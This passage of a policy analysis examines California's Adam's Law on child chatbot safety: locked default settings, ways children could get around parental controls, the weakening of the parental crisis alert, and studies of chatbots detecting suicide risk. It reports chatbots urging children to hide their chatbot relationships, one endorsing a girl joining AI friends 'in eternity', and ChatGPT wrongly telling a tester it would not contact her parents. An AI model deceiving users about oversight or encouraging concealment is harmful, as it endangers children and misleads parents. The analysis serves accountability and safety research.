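Teenagers aged 16 and 17 can continue a stored conversation without this counting as memory, as long as the operator doesn't use stored conversations to build a durable profile of them. The act has no such rule for younger children. This implies that a 14-year-old who planned an essay with a chatbot on Monday can't continue that conversation on Tuesday unless a parent has turned memory on. An operator could argue that a continued conversation is not a "prior" one, but that reading would make the rule for older teenagers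 unnecessary.

The act also bars an operator from turning on chatbot memory "by default" for a 16- or 17-year-old unless it has effective guardrails against "degradation" of its child safety measures. The concern seems to be that a chatbot that is safe in a fresh conversation may become less safe as it builds up a history with the user. The guardrails can include controls that stop memory from reinforcing, recalling or extending earlier conversations on topics the operator considers high-risk. They can also include research-backed technical controls, such as limits on conversations with many turns.

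This is hard to reconcile with the main rule, under which memory is off by default for every child. The special rule is probably an exception that lets an operator with good enough guardrails turn memory on from the start for older teenagers. It could instead mean that memory stays off until a parent turns it on, with the guardrails as an extra condition, but then the words "by default" would have no effect. If it is an exception, a 16-year-old with no linked parent could have memory from her first day on a service, while a 15-year-old could not.

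#### Notifications and time limits

By default, push notifications are off at all hours. TechNet's letter described an earlier ban that ran from midnight to 6 a.m. and, on school days, from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. The all-hours default is easier to implement, since the company doesn't need to know when a child is at school. But it has no exception for safety messages, so an operator that wanted to check on a child after a worrying conversation would have to wait until the child opened the app again.

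A child can chat for up to one hour in a single continuous session and up to two hours a day across all of the operator's companion chatbots. The session limit is easier to avoid than the daily limit because the act does not define a session or specify how long a break must last before a new one begins. A company that let children start again after thirty seconds might comply on a literal reading, although a court could decide that this was one session.

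TechNet objected that such limits are inappropriate for the full range of products the law covers, including a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for school work. The objection is fair, because a student who spends two hours on a history essay in the afternoon has no time left with the assistant for chemistry in the evening, though neither task has much to do with companionship. A parent can raise the limit, but only if they have linked an account.

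The limits also make no exception for a crisis. If a boy first mentions suicide in the last minute of his session, the company's duties under the crisis response protocol continue after the chat closes. The sensible design is to keep the referral and the helpline button on the screen.

### What a parent can change

Operators must let a parent adjust each of the four settings. The act sets no upper or lower bound, so a parent could cut the daily limit to 20 minutes or, apparently, remove it. A parent could also turn on memory and notifications for an 11-year-old. The defaults protect children from the company's choices and their own, but a permissive parent can override them.

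Operators must also let parents disable access completely for a child under 16. They don't have to offer this for older teenagers, though a parent could get close to it by setting a daily limit of a few minutes, if the operator's controls allow a limit that short.

If no parent account is linked to the child's, the settings stay fixed. A teenager who wants a third hour has to ask a parent to link an account, which may increase linking more than reminders to parents would. Read literally, the "actual knowledge" rule in section 21811 would stop even a linked parent from adjusting the defaults on services that treat every user as a child. That reading contradicts section 21812, and the wording is probably a drafting mistake.

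Only a parent may change the setting, which seems to prevent a child from making it stricter as well as looser. A 16-year-old who thinks she spends too long with a chatbot, for example, would need a parent to set a 30-minute limit. A prosecutor seems unlikely to object if she set it herself, and a company could avoid the problem by offering her a separate limit on top of the default.

### An alert compared with a lock

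For a child whose parents are not paying attention, a lock is clearly better. An alert works only if there is a linked parent to receive it, and the ballot measure's version covered only settings that the parent had already enabled or configured. It would not have helped a child whose parents had never heard of the controls, but locked defaults protect that child starting with the first conversation. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group that supported the bill, made a similar argument to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, writing that strict defaults reduce the burden on parents "who cannot realistically keep up with every new parental control".

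A watchful parent could use both an alert and a lock. With an alert alone, the parent learns of a change only after the child has made it, and the child can repeat it after the parent reverses it. A lock prevents the change, but the parent doesn't learn that the child tried to make it. An alert at 1 a.m. that a boy has just switched off his time limit might be his mother's first sign that something is wrong. A company could report blocked attempts to parents, but the act does not require it.

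A teenager who wants privacy may prefer the lock. An alert would let her take a third hour, but her parents would find out. She can't have the third hour without them under a lock, but if she never links an account, the company has no parent to send routine reports to. This could matter a great deal to a gay teenager who has not come out at home and uses a chatbot to think about it. But the lock gives older teenagers less independence, because a 17-year-old starts with the same two hours as a 9-year-old and only a parent can give him more.

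The legislature chose the better of the two designs for most children. But it could have combined them, as the June draft did, which would have dealt with some of the ways around the lock.

### Ways around the settings

#### Unlinking an account

The act does not specify who may unlink a child's account from a parent's, and it does not require the company to tell the parent when this happens. The lack of required notice for unlinking is the most serious consequence of removing the notice clause. Unlinking disables all of the parent's controls at once, so the June version of the clause would very likely have covered it.

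How much a child gains by unlinking depends on what the parent had chosen. Without a linked parent, the default settings "shall not be changed", which most naturally means the account goes back to the statutory defaults. If the parent had allowed four hours a day, the child's limit would drop to the default two, so the child would have little reason to unlink. If the parent had allowed only 30 minutes, the child would gain an hour and a half. If the parent had disabled access altogether, unlinking might restore it.

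If a company lets a child under 18 unlink without the parent's approval, a court could hold that the company is letting the child override a parent's decision, which the section is meant to prevent. The company would reply that only the *default* settings are locked, and that returning to a default is not changing it. It could avoid the argument by requiring the parent's approval.

Unlinking also closes the route for a crisis alert, while the mother may still believe that the company can reach her.

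When OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, it said it would notify the parent if a teenager unlinked the accounts. Adam's Law does not require OpenAI to keep that notice or other companies to adopt it. The Assembly committee's list of existing safeguards also includes parental tools from Meta and Snap, but it doesn't cover unlinking, so parents who use those tools would need to check. Of the safeguards listed, Kids Mode in xAI's Grok is the closest to the law's approach. It uses a PIN to prevent children from disabling the restrictions.

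#### A stand-in for the parent

The lock also depends on the company knowing who the parent is. The act defines a parent as a parent or legal guardian, but it has no procedure for verifying that a linked account belongs to one. A 15-year-old could ask an 18-year-old friend to link an account as his "parent" and remove every limit. An age check would not catch this, because the friend is an adult.

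A company that accepted any adult's account without question would have trouble showing that it complied, because an adult friend could then change settings that only a parent should be able to change. It is much less clear how thoroughly the company has to check. Asking every family for a birth certificate would be intrusive and would discourage parents from linking their accounts. Companies will probably settle for a weaker check, such as confirming that the linked account belongs to an adult and looking for signs that the adult is not the child's parent.

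The June draft's alert would not have helped with this trick, since it would have gone to the friend.

#### False ages, second accounts and other services

A child the company mistakes for an adult gets none of the default settings. The lock makes lying about age somewhat more tempting, because a teenager who can't change the settings or persuade a parent to change them may claim to be an adult instead. How often that works depends on age assurance, the methods the company uses to establish who is a child.

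A more modest workaround is to open a second account. The daily limit applies to the time that a "child user" spends, not to an account, so a new account should not give the child another two hours. In practice, the company can enforce this only if it can tell that both accounts belong to the same child. If the new account still carries the child's age bracket, it will have the default settings, but not any stricter ones that a parent chose for the first account. The notice clause would probably not have covered this either, because the child hasn't modified or disabled the parent's controls, only stopped using the account that has them.

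Switching to another company's chatbot is easier still, and legal. The two-hour limit covers only chatbots "under the operator's control", so a child who reaches it on one service can get two more hours on another. A combined limit would require companies to share how long each child had spent with their competitors, which would create a considerable privacy problem. Parents who want an overall limit are better off setting it on the phone.

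#### Controls outside the four defaults

Many products have parental controls that the law does not require. According to the Assembly committee, Meta's include summaries of a teenager's chats, restrictions on sensitive topics and limits on which types of chatbot a teenager can use. The rule on default settings does not cover these controls. If a father blocks a type of chatbot and his daughter unblocks it, the company has not broken that rule and has no duty to tell him. The June clause would probably have required a notice, because it applied to parental controls generally.

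Another part of section 21812 gives parents some protection. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from encouraging or instructing a child to get around any parental control, not just the four defaults, or to conceal usage. The committee quotes a December 2025 letter in which 42 state attorneys general passed on parents' reports of chatbots that told children to hide their relationships with the chatbots. But the rule covers only what the chatbot tells the child, so it doesn't apply when a child turns off a control in the settings menu without the chatbot's encouragement.

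The ban on dark patterns may help in extreme cases. The act defines these as design choices that substantially impair a user's autonomy or decision-making, and it forbids them in the interfaces for the features and controls that section 21812 requires. A company that showed children a large "unlink" button whenever their time ran out would risk violating the ban.

The act does not stop a company from sending the alerts that the legislature dropped. The act's data rules have a user-safety exception that would probably cover the alerts, and its definition of a parental control includes "transparency tools". A company that sends them should tell children about them before the accounts are linked, so that a teenager who would be in danger at home can decide against linking.

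## How did the crisis alert change before the bill passed?

The first full version of SB 1119, from March 25, 2026, required operators to alert a parent within 24 hours if a child with a linked account was at serious risk. The Senate cut the deadline to 12 hours in April. The alert remained mandatory until August 28, three days before the final vote, when the Assembly added the helpline as an alternative.

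### Why the bill had an alert

Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the stricter bill of 2025, writing that its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally lead to "a total ban" on minors using chatbots. He added that teenagers had to learn to use AI safely, according to the veto message quoted by the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee. A law that lets children keep using chatbots still has to deal with conversations that go wrong, and telling a parent is one way to do that.

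OpenAI and Common Sense Media began working together on their ballot measure in January 2026. On March 18, its critics published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, an advocacy group, complained of "numerous loopholes" and weak enforcement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The California Chamber of Commerce also wanted the issue handled in the legislature, where it said all stakeholders could take part. The two sponsors halted the measure.

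SB 1119 began as a placeholder that declared an intent to legislate on chatbots and children's safety. A full bill replaced it on March 25, a week after the open letter.

AB 2023, the Assembly's version of the bill, was identical to SB 1119 in April and passed its first committee 13 to 2. Maria Raine, Adam's mother, testified for the bills that week, according to *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, from Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's office. SB 1119 took its penalty amounts from AB 2023, but the August changes to the alert appear only in SB 1119.

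### The alert in each version

The marked-up bill texts in the CalMatters database confirm that the spring version had a 24-hour deadline. They also include an August 17 version that was stricter on suicide than either the June draft or the enacted law.

| Version | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Signs in the child's account of a substantial risk of a "covered harm" | 24 hours | Linked parent | None |
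| April 28 and June 25 (June draft) | Same | 12 hours | Linked parent | None |
| August 17 | The operator knows or should know of conversations related to suicide or self-harm | 12 hours | Linked parent; the child is told too | None |
| August 28 (enacted text) | The operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm | As soon as practicable | Linked parent, with notice to the child | The operator can offer a direct helpline connection instead; an alert must not risk serious harm to the child |

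#### The June draft

The June draft's alert covered much more than suicide. It applied to "covered harm", which meant physical or financial harm, severe emotional harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. A parent could have received an alert if a chatbot encouraged a child to starve herself or to spend her savings. The enacted alert does not cover the spending, and it probably doesn't cover the starvation either, because another part of the act lists disordered eating separately from self-harm.

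But the June draft may have missed many suicidal children. It covered a harm only if chatbot use "proximately caused" it, meaning that the link was close enough for the law to assign responsibility. Suppose a boy was planning to end his life because of bullying at school, and the chatbot had responded well. The draft, read strictly, required no alert because the chatbot hadn't caused the danger. A company that sent one anyway might also have seemed to admit that its product was to blame. A court could have read the clause more broadly, but a crisis alert shouldn't depend on what caused the crisis.

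The April, June and August 17 versions called the alerts "default notifications", which suggests that someone could turn them off. None specified whether the parent or the child could do so. The June draft separately required disabled controls to be reported, so a parent might have learned if the child had turned the alerts off.

#### The August 17 version

The August 17 amendments removed the causation problem by requiring the operator to alert the parent about any conversation "related to suicide or self-harm", even if the child was afraid of that parent. This broad trigger would have covered an essay on *Hamlet*, or a girl asking how to help a suicidal friend. Unlike the June draft, the amendments also required the operator to tell the child about the alert.

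The August 17 amendments also added a duty, absent from the June draft, to contact parents after a death or serious self-harm. An operator that knew or had reason to know of either would have had 12 hours to review the child's conversations, notify a parent if possible, and report the matter to local authorities and the state Attorney General. The enacted text keeps only the notice to the parent, without the 12-hour deadline.

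#### What the enacted text gained and lost

Linked parents can no longer count on an alert, which is the biggest loss, but the narrower trigger also matters. If a 15-year-old with a linked account tells a chatbot that she plans to end her life next month, the August 17 version would have required an alert within 12 hours. The June draft would have required one if the chatbot was a cause of the danger. Under the enacted text, a referral to a crisis service may be enough because the threat is not yet imminent.

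The enacted text is better for two groups of children. It adds an exception for children with a dangerous parent, which no earlier version had. It also provides the helpline connection for children without a linked account, who would have received only the ordinary referral under earlier versions. An operator that relies on the helpline for everyone also avoids sending parents false alarms.

The change of deadline from 12 hours to "as soon as practicable" is harder to judge. A fixed limit is easier to enforce, but this one would have let a company wait until morning when a child might attempt suicide that night. "As soon as practicable" should mean minutes for an automated system, but it could also mean more than 12 hours for a company that can show why it needed the time.

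The required warning to children hardly changed. Every version from March onward made operators warn children with linked accounts that a parent might hear about risks to their "safety or well-being". That wording fitted the spring alert, which covered many kinds of harm. In August the legislature narrowed the alert but not the warning, so the warning now describes far more than the law requires companies to report.

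### What each side asked for

The published letters and summaries contain little about the alert. Most of the argument was about audits, lawsuits, and how human a chatbot should be allowed to seem.

The cut from 24 to 12 hours for notifying a parent came through the Senate privacy committee, which suggested amendments in its April analysis that would "reduce the time". None of the letters quoted in the analysis includes this request.

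#### Child-safety and privacy groups

The Children's Advocacy Institute, at the University of San Diego School of Law, opposed the bill in the spring because it considered the bill too weak. In a letter quoted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026), it argued that no law would protect children adequately unless it stopped companies from emotionally manipulating them into coming back. It also objected to protecting children only from "severe" harm. Since the alert then depended on covered harm, this objection was indirectly a request for a wider alert.

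By July the institute and Parent Collective, another early opponent, had moved to supporting the bill if its authors amended it. Both wanted it to include parts of a New York bill that built on AB 1064. CFT, a teachers' union, asked for a ban on programming chatbots to simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children.

They got some of this. The August 17 version barred chatbots from expressing romantic interest in, or emotional attachment to, a child. The August 28 amendments removed the ban on expressing emotional attachment but kept the ban on romantic interest. When the bill passed, Parent Collective was again listed as an opponent, and the Children's Advocacy Institute was listed as neither a supporter nor an opponent.

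Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, also offered to support the bill if it was amended. The group wanted audits every two years instead of every year, which the enacted text provides. It also wanted the bill to cover users of all ages, which the legislature did not accept. An alert to parents would make little sense for most adults, but a direct helpline connection could help them as much as it helps teenagers.

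In their December 2025 letter to chatbot developers, the 42 state attorneys general made a request that came closer to the alert. They asked each company to publish a protocol on whether and when it would report conversations about self-harm to parents, mental health professionals and the police. That would have left the decision with each company, as the enacted law largely does.

#### Industry groups

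The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of trade associations that opposed the bill unless it was amended. The coalition said that severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child" was nearly impossible to interpret, because children differ so much in age and resilience. It had a point about the alert, which would have required an operator to predict this kind of harm, decide whether its own product would be the cause, and contact a parent within 12 hours. The coalition also objected to the audits, the risk assessments, the privacy rules, and what it considered excessive penalties. None of the concerns in the Assembly committee's summary was a direct objection to telling parents.

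Some of the coalition's requests succeeded early. In April it asked for the privacy and discrimination parts of the definition of "covered harm" to refer to existing law, and the April 28 version made that change.

When TechNet discussed the alert, it complained about duplication. SB 243 already required a crisis protocol, and SB 1119 would add another with a parental alert, so TechNet asked whether companies would have to run two protocols for the same situation. It asked the bill's authors to harmonize the two laws. Its letter still cited the 24-hour deadline, which was out of date by the July hearing.

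The August 17 amendments removed only part of the overlap with SB 243. They deleted SB 243's three rules for known minors, a change the final Senate floor analysis describes as striking "overlapping provisions". This supports the view that the early 2027 gap in those protections is a side effect of removing duplication. The amendments left SB 243's crisis protocol in place, so companies still have two sets of crisis duties, although one procedure can satisfy both.

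The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, argued that yearly risk assessments and audits would cost small companies disproportionately. It also called the ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies too vague and warned that it might violate the First Amendment. The August 17 version replaced that ban with one on excessive praise or flattery. Amendments that month also exempted companies with revenue under $500 million from the audits, which partly addresses the network's complaint, but the alert requirement applies to companies of any size.

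### The August 28 amendments and the Altman reports

The August 28 amendments made the alert optional and named the law after Adam Raine. They dropped a general duty, added on August 17, to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors. They also removed punitive damages and limited family lawsuits to violations of certain duties, which still include the crisis protocol.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to speak with Newsom that week to influence the legislation, according to a Politico report described in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety*. A person familiar with the matter told Gizmodo that the two men did not speak directly that week. OpenAI would not comment on the record about the outreach.

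The report and the denial could both be true, since Altman could have tried to reach Newsom and failed, and the denial doesn't address contact through staff. Gizmodo describes any role Altman played in the amendments as unclear, and it highlights the narrowing of family lawsuits rather than the change to the alert. Nothing in the reporting connects Altman with the helpline option.

In a letter to Newsom dated August 28, OpenAI (2026) "strongly" supported the bill. It listed provisions it backed, including connecting young people with "crisis-support resources when serious safety risks arise" and giving parents tools to guide and limit their children's use. The list does not mention alerts to parents.

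That omission is weak evidence, because the bill had required referrals to crisis services since March, and the phrase about crisis resources could equally describe the old referral or the new helpline option. Elsewhere in the letter, OpenAI points out that its parental controls notify families in high-risk situations. The company evidently did not oppose such alerts in principle, though offering them voluntarily carries less legal risk than having to send one within 12 hours whenever it "should know" about a conversation.

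The letter is more specific about memory. OpenAI argues that memory helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently and recognize concerning patterns, and it praises lawmakers for preserving responsible uses of it. The August 28 amendments loosened the memory rules for 16- and 17-year-olds. The final text matches the company's preference on this point, but the letter doesn't show that OpenAI's position led to the change.

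The legislature's documents contain no explanation of why the alert changed. The final Senate floor analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, summarizes the Assembly's amendments in one sentence. That sentence mentions definitions, disclosures, risk assessments, audits, memory, advertising and enforcement, but not the crisis alert or the fact that telling a parent had become optional.

Some plausible reasons for the change have nothing to do with lobbying. The August 17 trigger was far too broad and had no exception for abusive parents. But the legislature could have fixed both problems without making the alert optional for every linked family. It could have kept the alert compulsory for imminent threats, added the exception, and also required the helpline connection.

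### The final votes

The Assembly passed the bill on August 31 by 69 votes to 4, with six members not voting. Carl DeMaio, Stan Ellis, Alexandra Macedo and David Tangipa voted against it. The authors' statement that night gives the count as 64 to 4, probably because Assembly members can add their votes after the roll call.

The Senate passed the bill 39–0 on May 19, when it still included the compulsory 12-hour alert, so that vote doesn't show that senators preferred the enacted version. The Assembly then amended the bill and returned it to the Senate, which approved the changes on the night of August 31.

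In its statement on the bill's passage, the Office of Senator Steve Padilla listed "provisions requiring notice to a parent" when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm. It did not mention that an operator could choose the helpline instead. This omission may have contributed to press reports that the law requires such alerts, since reporters relying on the statement would have had no reason to think otherwise. In the same statement, Wicks said that the bill's authors had negotiated for months and "held the line on the essential safeguards". They kept the parent-only default settings and the families' right to sue, but gave up a good deal on the alert.

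## How can a chatbot tell that a child is in danger?

Adam's Law does not prescribe a method for finding children at risk of suicide or self-harm. A company can rely on the chatbot's own replies, on separate software that scans conversations, on employees who check what the software flags, or on a combination of these. Current chatbots respond to an open statement of suicidal thoughts almost every time, but they often miss hints. Parental alert systems are harder to judge from outside. One detailed test of ChatGPT's alerts used more than a dozen new accounts for fictional teenagers in crisis, and no alert arrived.

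### From a message to a decision

Detection starts with the model that writes the replies. When a child mentions suicide, the model's training and the company's hidden instructions shape its reply, which can refer the child to a helpline within seconds. But the reply appears only in the chat, so it doesn't alert anyone else.

To alert anyone, the company needs another system, usually a classifier, which is software that scores how likely a piece of text is to indicate, say, suicidal intent. Any score above a threshold chosen by the company raises a flag. A classifier that reads one message at a time is fast and needs little computing power, but it can't distinguish "I can't do this anymore" about algebra from the same words after an hour of despairing messages. One that reads the whole conversation has that context, but it needs more computing power and has to run again as the conversation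 grows.

When OpenAI's software detects potential self-harm by a teenager, a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation, according to the company's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts a linked parent by email, text message and push alert, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI said it would rather raise some false alarms than stay silent. At the time, it was still working out when to contact emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent.

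OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar system for adults, who can name someone for the company to notify. When the software flags a conversation, ChatGPT first tells the user that this person may be notified. Human reviewers then read the case and decide whether to send a short notice, which gives the general reason but no chat details. OpenAI aims to review these cases in under an hour, which is fast for human review, but a user who is about to hurt themselves may do so before the review ends.

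Neither announcement gives the software's error rates or the reviewers' criteria. OpenAI's tests for contacting someone, "acute distress" and "a serious safety concern", differ from the credible and imminent threat that triggers the stronger duties in Adam's Law. A teenager can be in acute distress without being about to attempt suicide, so OpenAI may already intend to alert parents in more cases than the law covers.

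Human reviewers don't always agree on when risk begins in a conversation. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a layered detection system that agreed almost perfectly with clinical annotators on whether a conversation contained risk. But in the conversations where at least two annotators found risk, they placed its start at the same turn only 61.3% of the time. Deciding whether danger is "imminent" also involves judging timing, so two careful companies could read the same conversation and act at different points.

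### Open statements and hints

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. Clinicians developed the opening statements, which ranged from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. The chatbots recommended outside help in 99.7% of their first replies. The scripts didn't state the user's age, but a chatbot seems unlikely to do worse on such plain statements if it knows the user is 14.

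Companion apps may be worse than general assistants at recognizing when a teenager needs help. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 chatbots on three simulated teenage emergencies each: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two pediatricians rated the replies without knowing which chatbot had produced them. General assistants recognized that the teenager needed more help in 27 of 30 conversations. Companion apps did so in 18 of 45, and referred the teenager to a specific resource in 5 of the 45.

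That study dates from the first half of 2025, and companies have since replaced many of the models. The gap still matters because the large 2026 tests mostly cover the big developers' general-purpose models, and a parent can learn little about a small companion app from a good score for one of those.

Hints are much harder for chatbots. For *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with twelve clinicians to build 106 scenarios involving teenagers aged 13 to 17. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, adapting to each reply. The researchers ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, including recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7. In half of the conversations, they also gave the chatbot the user's age range and instructed it to prioritize safety.

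Telling chatbots that they were talking to a child cut their overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, with most of the benefit in areas such as emotional dependence. But it doesn't seem to help them recognize veiled warnings. With or without the instruction, chatbots failed to respond to indirect suicide risk 52% of the time, and their failure rate was close to 75% when self-harm came up.

The absolute failure rates are probably higher than they would be in typical conversations, because Mock and colleagues tested several versions of each scenario and counted a chatbot as failing if it failed in any of them. They also used another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the judge. It matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of a sample of judgments, but most of those were about whether a criterion applied, and agreement was weaker on the quality of the replies. These problems affect both halves of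 the experiment, though, so they don't explain why the instruction failed to help with indirect risk.

Some older chatbots also missed indirect references to suicide. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) tested ten therapy and companion bots. All ten responded to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but when a simulated girl with depression spoke of joining her AI friends "in eternity", three missed the meaning and supported the idea.

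#### Noticing a risk and acting on it

Some chatbots write out their reasoning before they reply, which partly shows where detection fails. Mock and colleagues found that this reasoning identified a warning sign as a safety concern in 69% of opening turns, and in 89% of turns after the teenager had fully disclosed the problem. In most of the other opening turns, the reasoning mentioned the detail without connecting it to any danger.

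Identifying a risk helped little unless the chatbot's reasoning also planned every action the situation called for. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it identified the risk but left out a needed action, and 14% when it planned them all. These figures are approximate, because the saved reasoning may leave out some of what shaped a reply and an automated judge did the labeling. They suggest that a company shouldn't treat a bland reply as evidence that nothing was wrong. A separate classifier could flag the child's message even when the chatbot's reply ignores the risk.

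### Long conversations and refused help

In November 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI, which then ran on Llama 4. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that all four usually handled a single clear statement well, but in longer conversations they missed signs spread over several messages, or followed a tangent and lost the main concern. All four companies have since released newer models. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found a similar decline in another model, which became less likely to refer the user to a specific resource as a conversation went on.

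A dedicated detection system may be more reliable in long conversations. The one in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* performed about as well on conversations of 11 to 18 turns as on shorter ones. But 18 turns is very short compared with the months of conversations in the Raine case.

Sometimes the early messages in a conversation don't show that a child is in danger. *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a benchmark built from Chinese group chats, includes cases of attempted suicide, its highest risk level. Models recognized these cases poorly at first and did much better only after they had most of the conversation. People in a group chat may disclose things differently from a child alone with a chatbot, but the result is a reason not to score only the opening messages.

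Many teenagers will also refuse help when a chatbot offers it. In the tests by Nepal and colleagues, the scripted user turned down each referral, up to ten times. After a single refusal, eight of the chatbots stopped mentioning outside help in at least half of their conversations. For all five chatbots tested in two consecutive versions, the newer version stopped sooner.

A chatbot that stops referring the user to help may still be keeping track of the danger. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through almost all ten refusals, but once the user changed the subject, it asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies.

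A chatbot often can't tell a passing thought from a plan for tonight without asking. ChatGPT appears to have become worse at asking teenagers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, on August 18, 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published that October, compares replies to the same mental-health prompts before and after the launch. When psychiatrists thought a prompt warranted a crisis resource, nearly every reply before the launch contained a question, often a safety check, but only 13% did afterwards.

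On suicide and self-harm prompts, the share of ChatGPT's replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 88% to 77%. The new teen settings may not be the cause, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing. However, across all the prompts that warranted a crisis resource, ChatGPT encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult 94% of the time, up from 87%.

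### A test of ChatGPT's parental alerts

OpenAI objected to the 2025 assessment because it didn't reflect safeguards such as parental notifications (Education Week, 2025). The complaint was reasonable, since Common Sense Media had left notification systems out of that test. Its Youth AI Safety Institute tested them in 2026.

The testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent account. They played four fictional teenagers: one was suicidal, one self-harmed and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were explicit from the first few exchanges. OpenAI's target is to notify a parent within an hour, but none of these accounts ever produced an alert.

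Accounts with a longer history did produce a few alerts to parents. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, one account received 990 prompts over several weeks, and its linked parent account got two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, a different account received 450 prompts and produced two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the subject. Neither of these later alerts gave the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger was current.

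The Youth AI Safety Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's accumulated history than on how serious a disclosure is. The results fit that conclusion, but four alerts are weak evidence. OpenAI disputed the findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). It had told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some test accounts had been linked for less time and others for longer, so the delay can't explain all the missing alerts. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's reviewers saw some of the conversations and recognized them as tests.

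The system performed better than its two alerts in 450 prompts suggest. Psychiatrists judged that only 251 of those prompts warranted a crisis resource, many of them for conditions other than suicide or self-harm, and a parent doesn't need a separate alert for each message. The fictional suicidal girl also lived with an abusive father and mentioned her fear of him, so an alert to him would probably be the wrong response under Adam's Law.

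The missing alerts for the other teenagers are harder to excuse. In the institute's tests of mental-health apps designed for teenagers, the same kind of disclosure led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. Those apps presumably monitor far fewer conversations. But OpenAI tells parents that its alerts cover high-risk situations, and a parent who has linked an account would expect an alert in a case this clear.

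ChatGPT also told one tester that it wouldn't contact her parents, even though parental alerts were on. From July 2027, that kind of reply would contradict the disclosure that Adam's Law requires for children with linked accounts.

Common Sense Media had been OpenAI's partner on the ballot measure earlier that year. The institute says on its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* page that it takes money from philanthropy and industry, including the makers of some products it tests, and that it keeps full editorial control. If those ties influenced the report, they probably softened it rather than made it harsher.

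An alert system for children doesn't work if the company thinks the child is an adult. The testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days on subjects such as middle-school homework and locker combinations. ChatGPT never switched these accounts to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and it acknowledged their age in its replies. The age signal that Adam's Law relies on should identify some children who register as adults, if someone entered the right age on the phone.

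### Why most flags could be wrong

OpenAI describes serious safety situations as "rare". In October 2025, it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That estimate covered users of all ages, and a plan or intention is not always an imminent threat. SB 243's annual reports will add counts of crisis referrals from July 2027, but many of those referrals will be responses to passing remarks.

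*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 US adolescents, in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to self-harm. The figure is alarming as a measure of what chatbots write, but it doesn't show how many children are in immediate danger.

If imminent danger is rare, even an accurate detector will mostly flag children who are not in imminent danger. Suppose a hypothetical service has 1,000,000 child users, of whom 1,000 are at imminent risk. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90% of the children at risk. The detector's specificity is the share of the other children that it does not flag.

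| Illustrative example | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Children at risk, flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Children at risk, missed | 100 | 100 |
| Other children, flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 8% | About 47% |

With 99% specificity, more than nine in ten flags are wrong, because the detector mistakenly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 children who are not at risk. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces these false flags to 999, but slightly more than half of all flags are still wrong.

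Repeated checks make this worse. Suppose the 99.9% applies to each conversation, and a child who is not at risk has 30 conversations a month. If errors were independent, the child would have about a 3% chance of at least one false flag that month, which comes to almost 30,000 children across the service. Real errors are not independent, since a teenager who writes gloomy song lyrics will set off the same detector repeatedly. Even so, a company should measure false alarms per child as well as per message.

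Human review can remove many false alarms. If reviewers in the 99% example confirmed 90% of the true cases and rejected 95% of the false ones, they would pass on 810 children at risk and about 500 others, so roughly 62% of the alerts would be right. But they would dismiss 90 children who were in danger, on top of the 100 the software had missed. They would also have to read 10,890 conversations urgently, which would take about 900 hours at five minutes each.

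#### What each mistake costs

A child whose risk goes undetected may not be connected to a helpline or get a call from a parent who could have stepped in, and could die. The company can miss fewer children by lowering its threshold for flagging them, but it will then flag more children who are not at risk.

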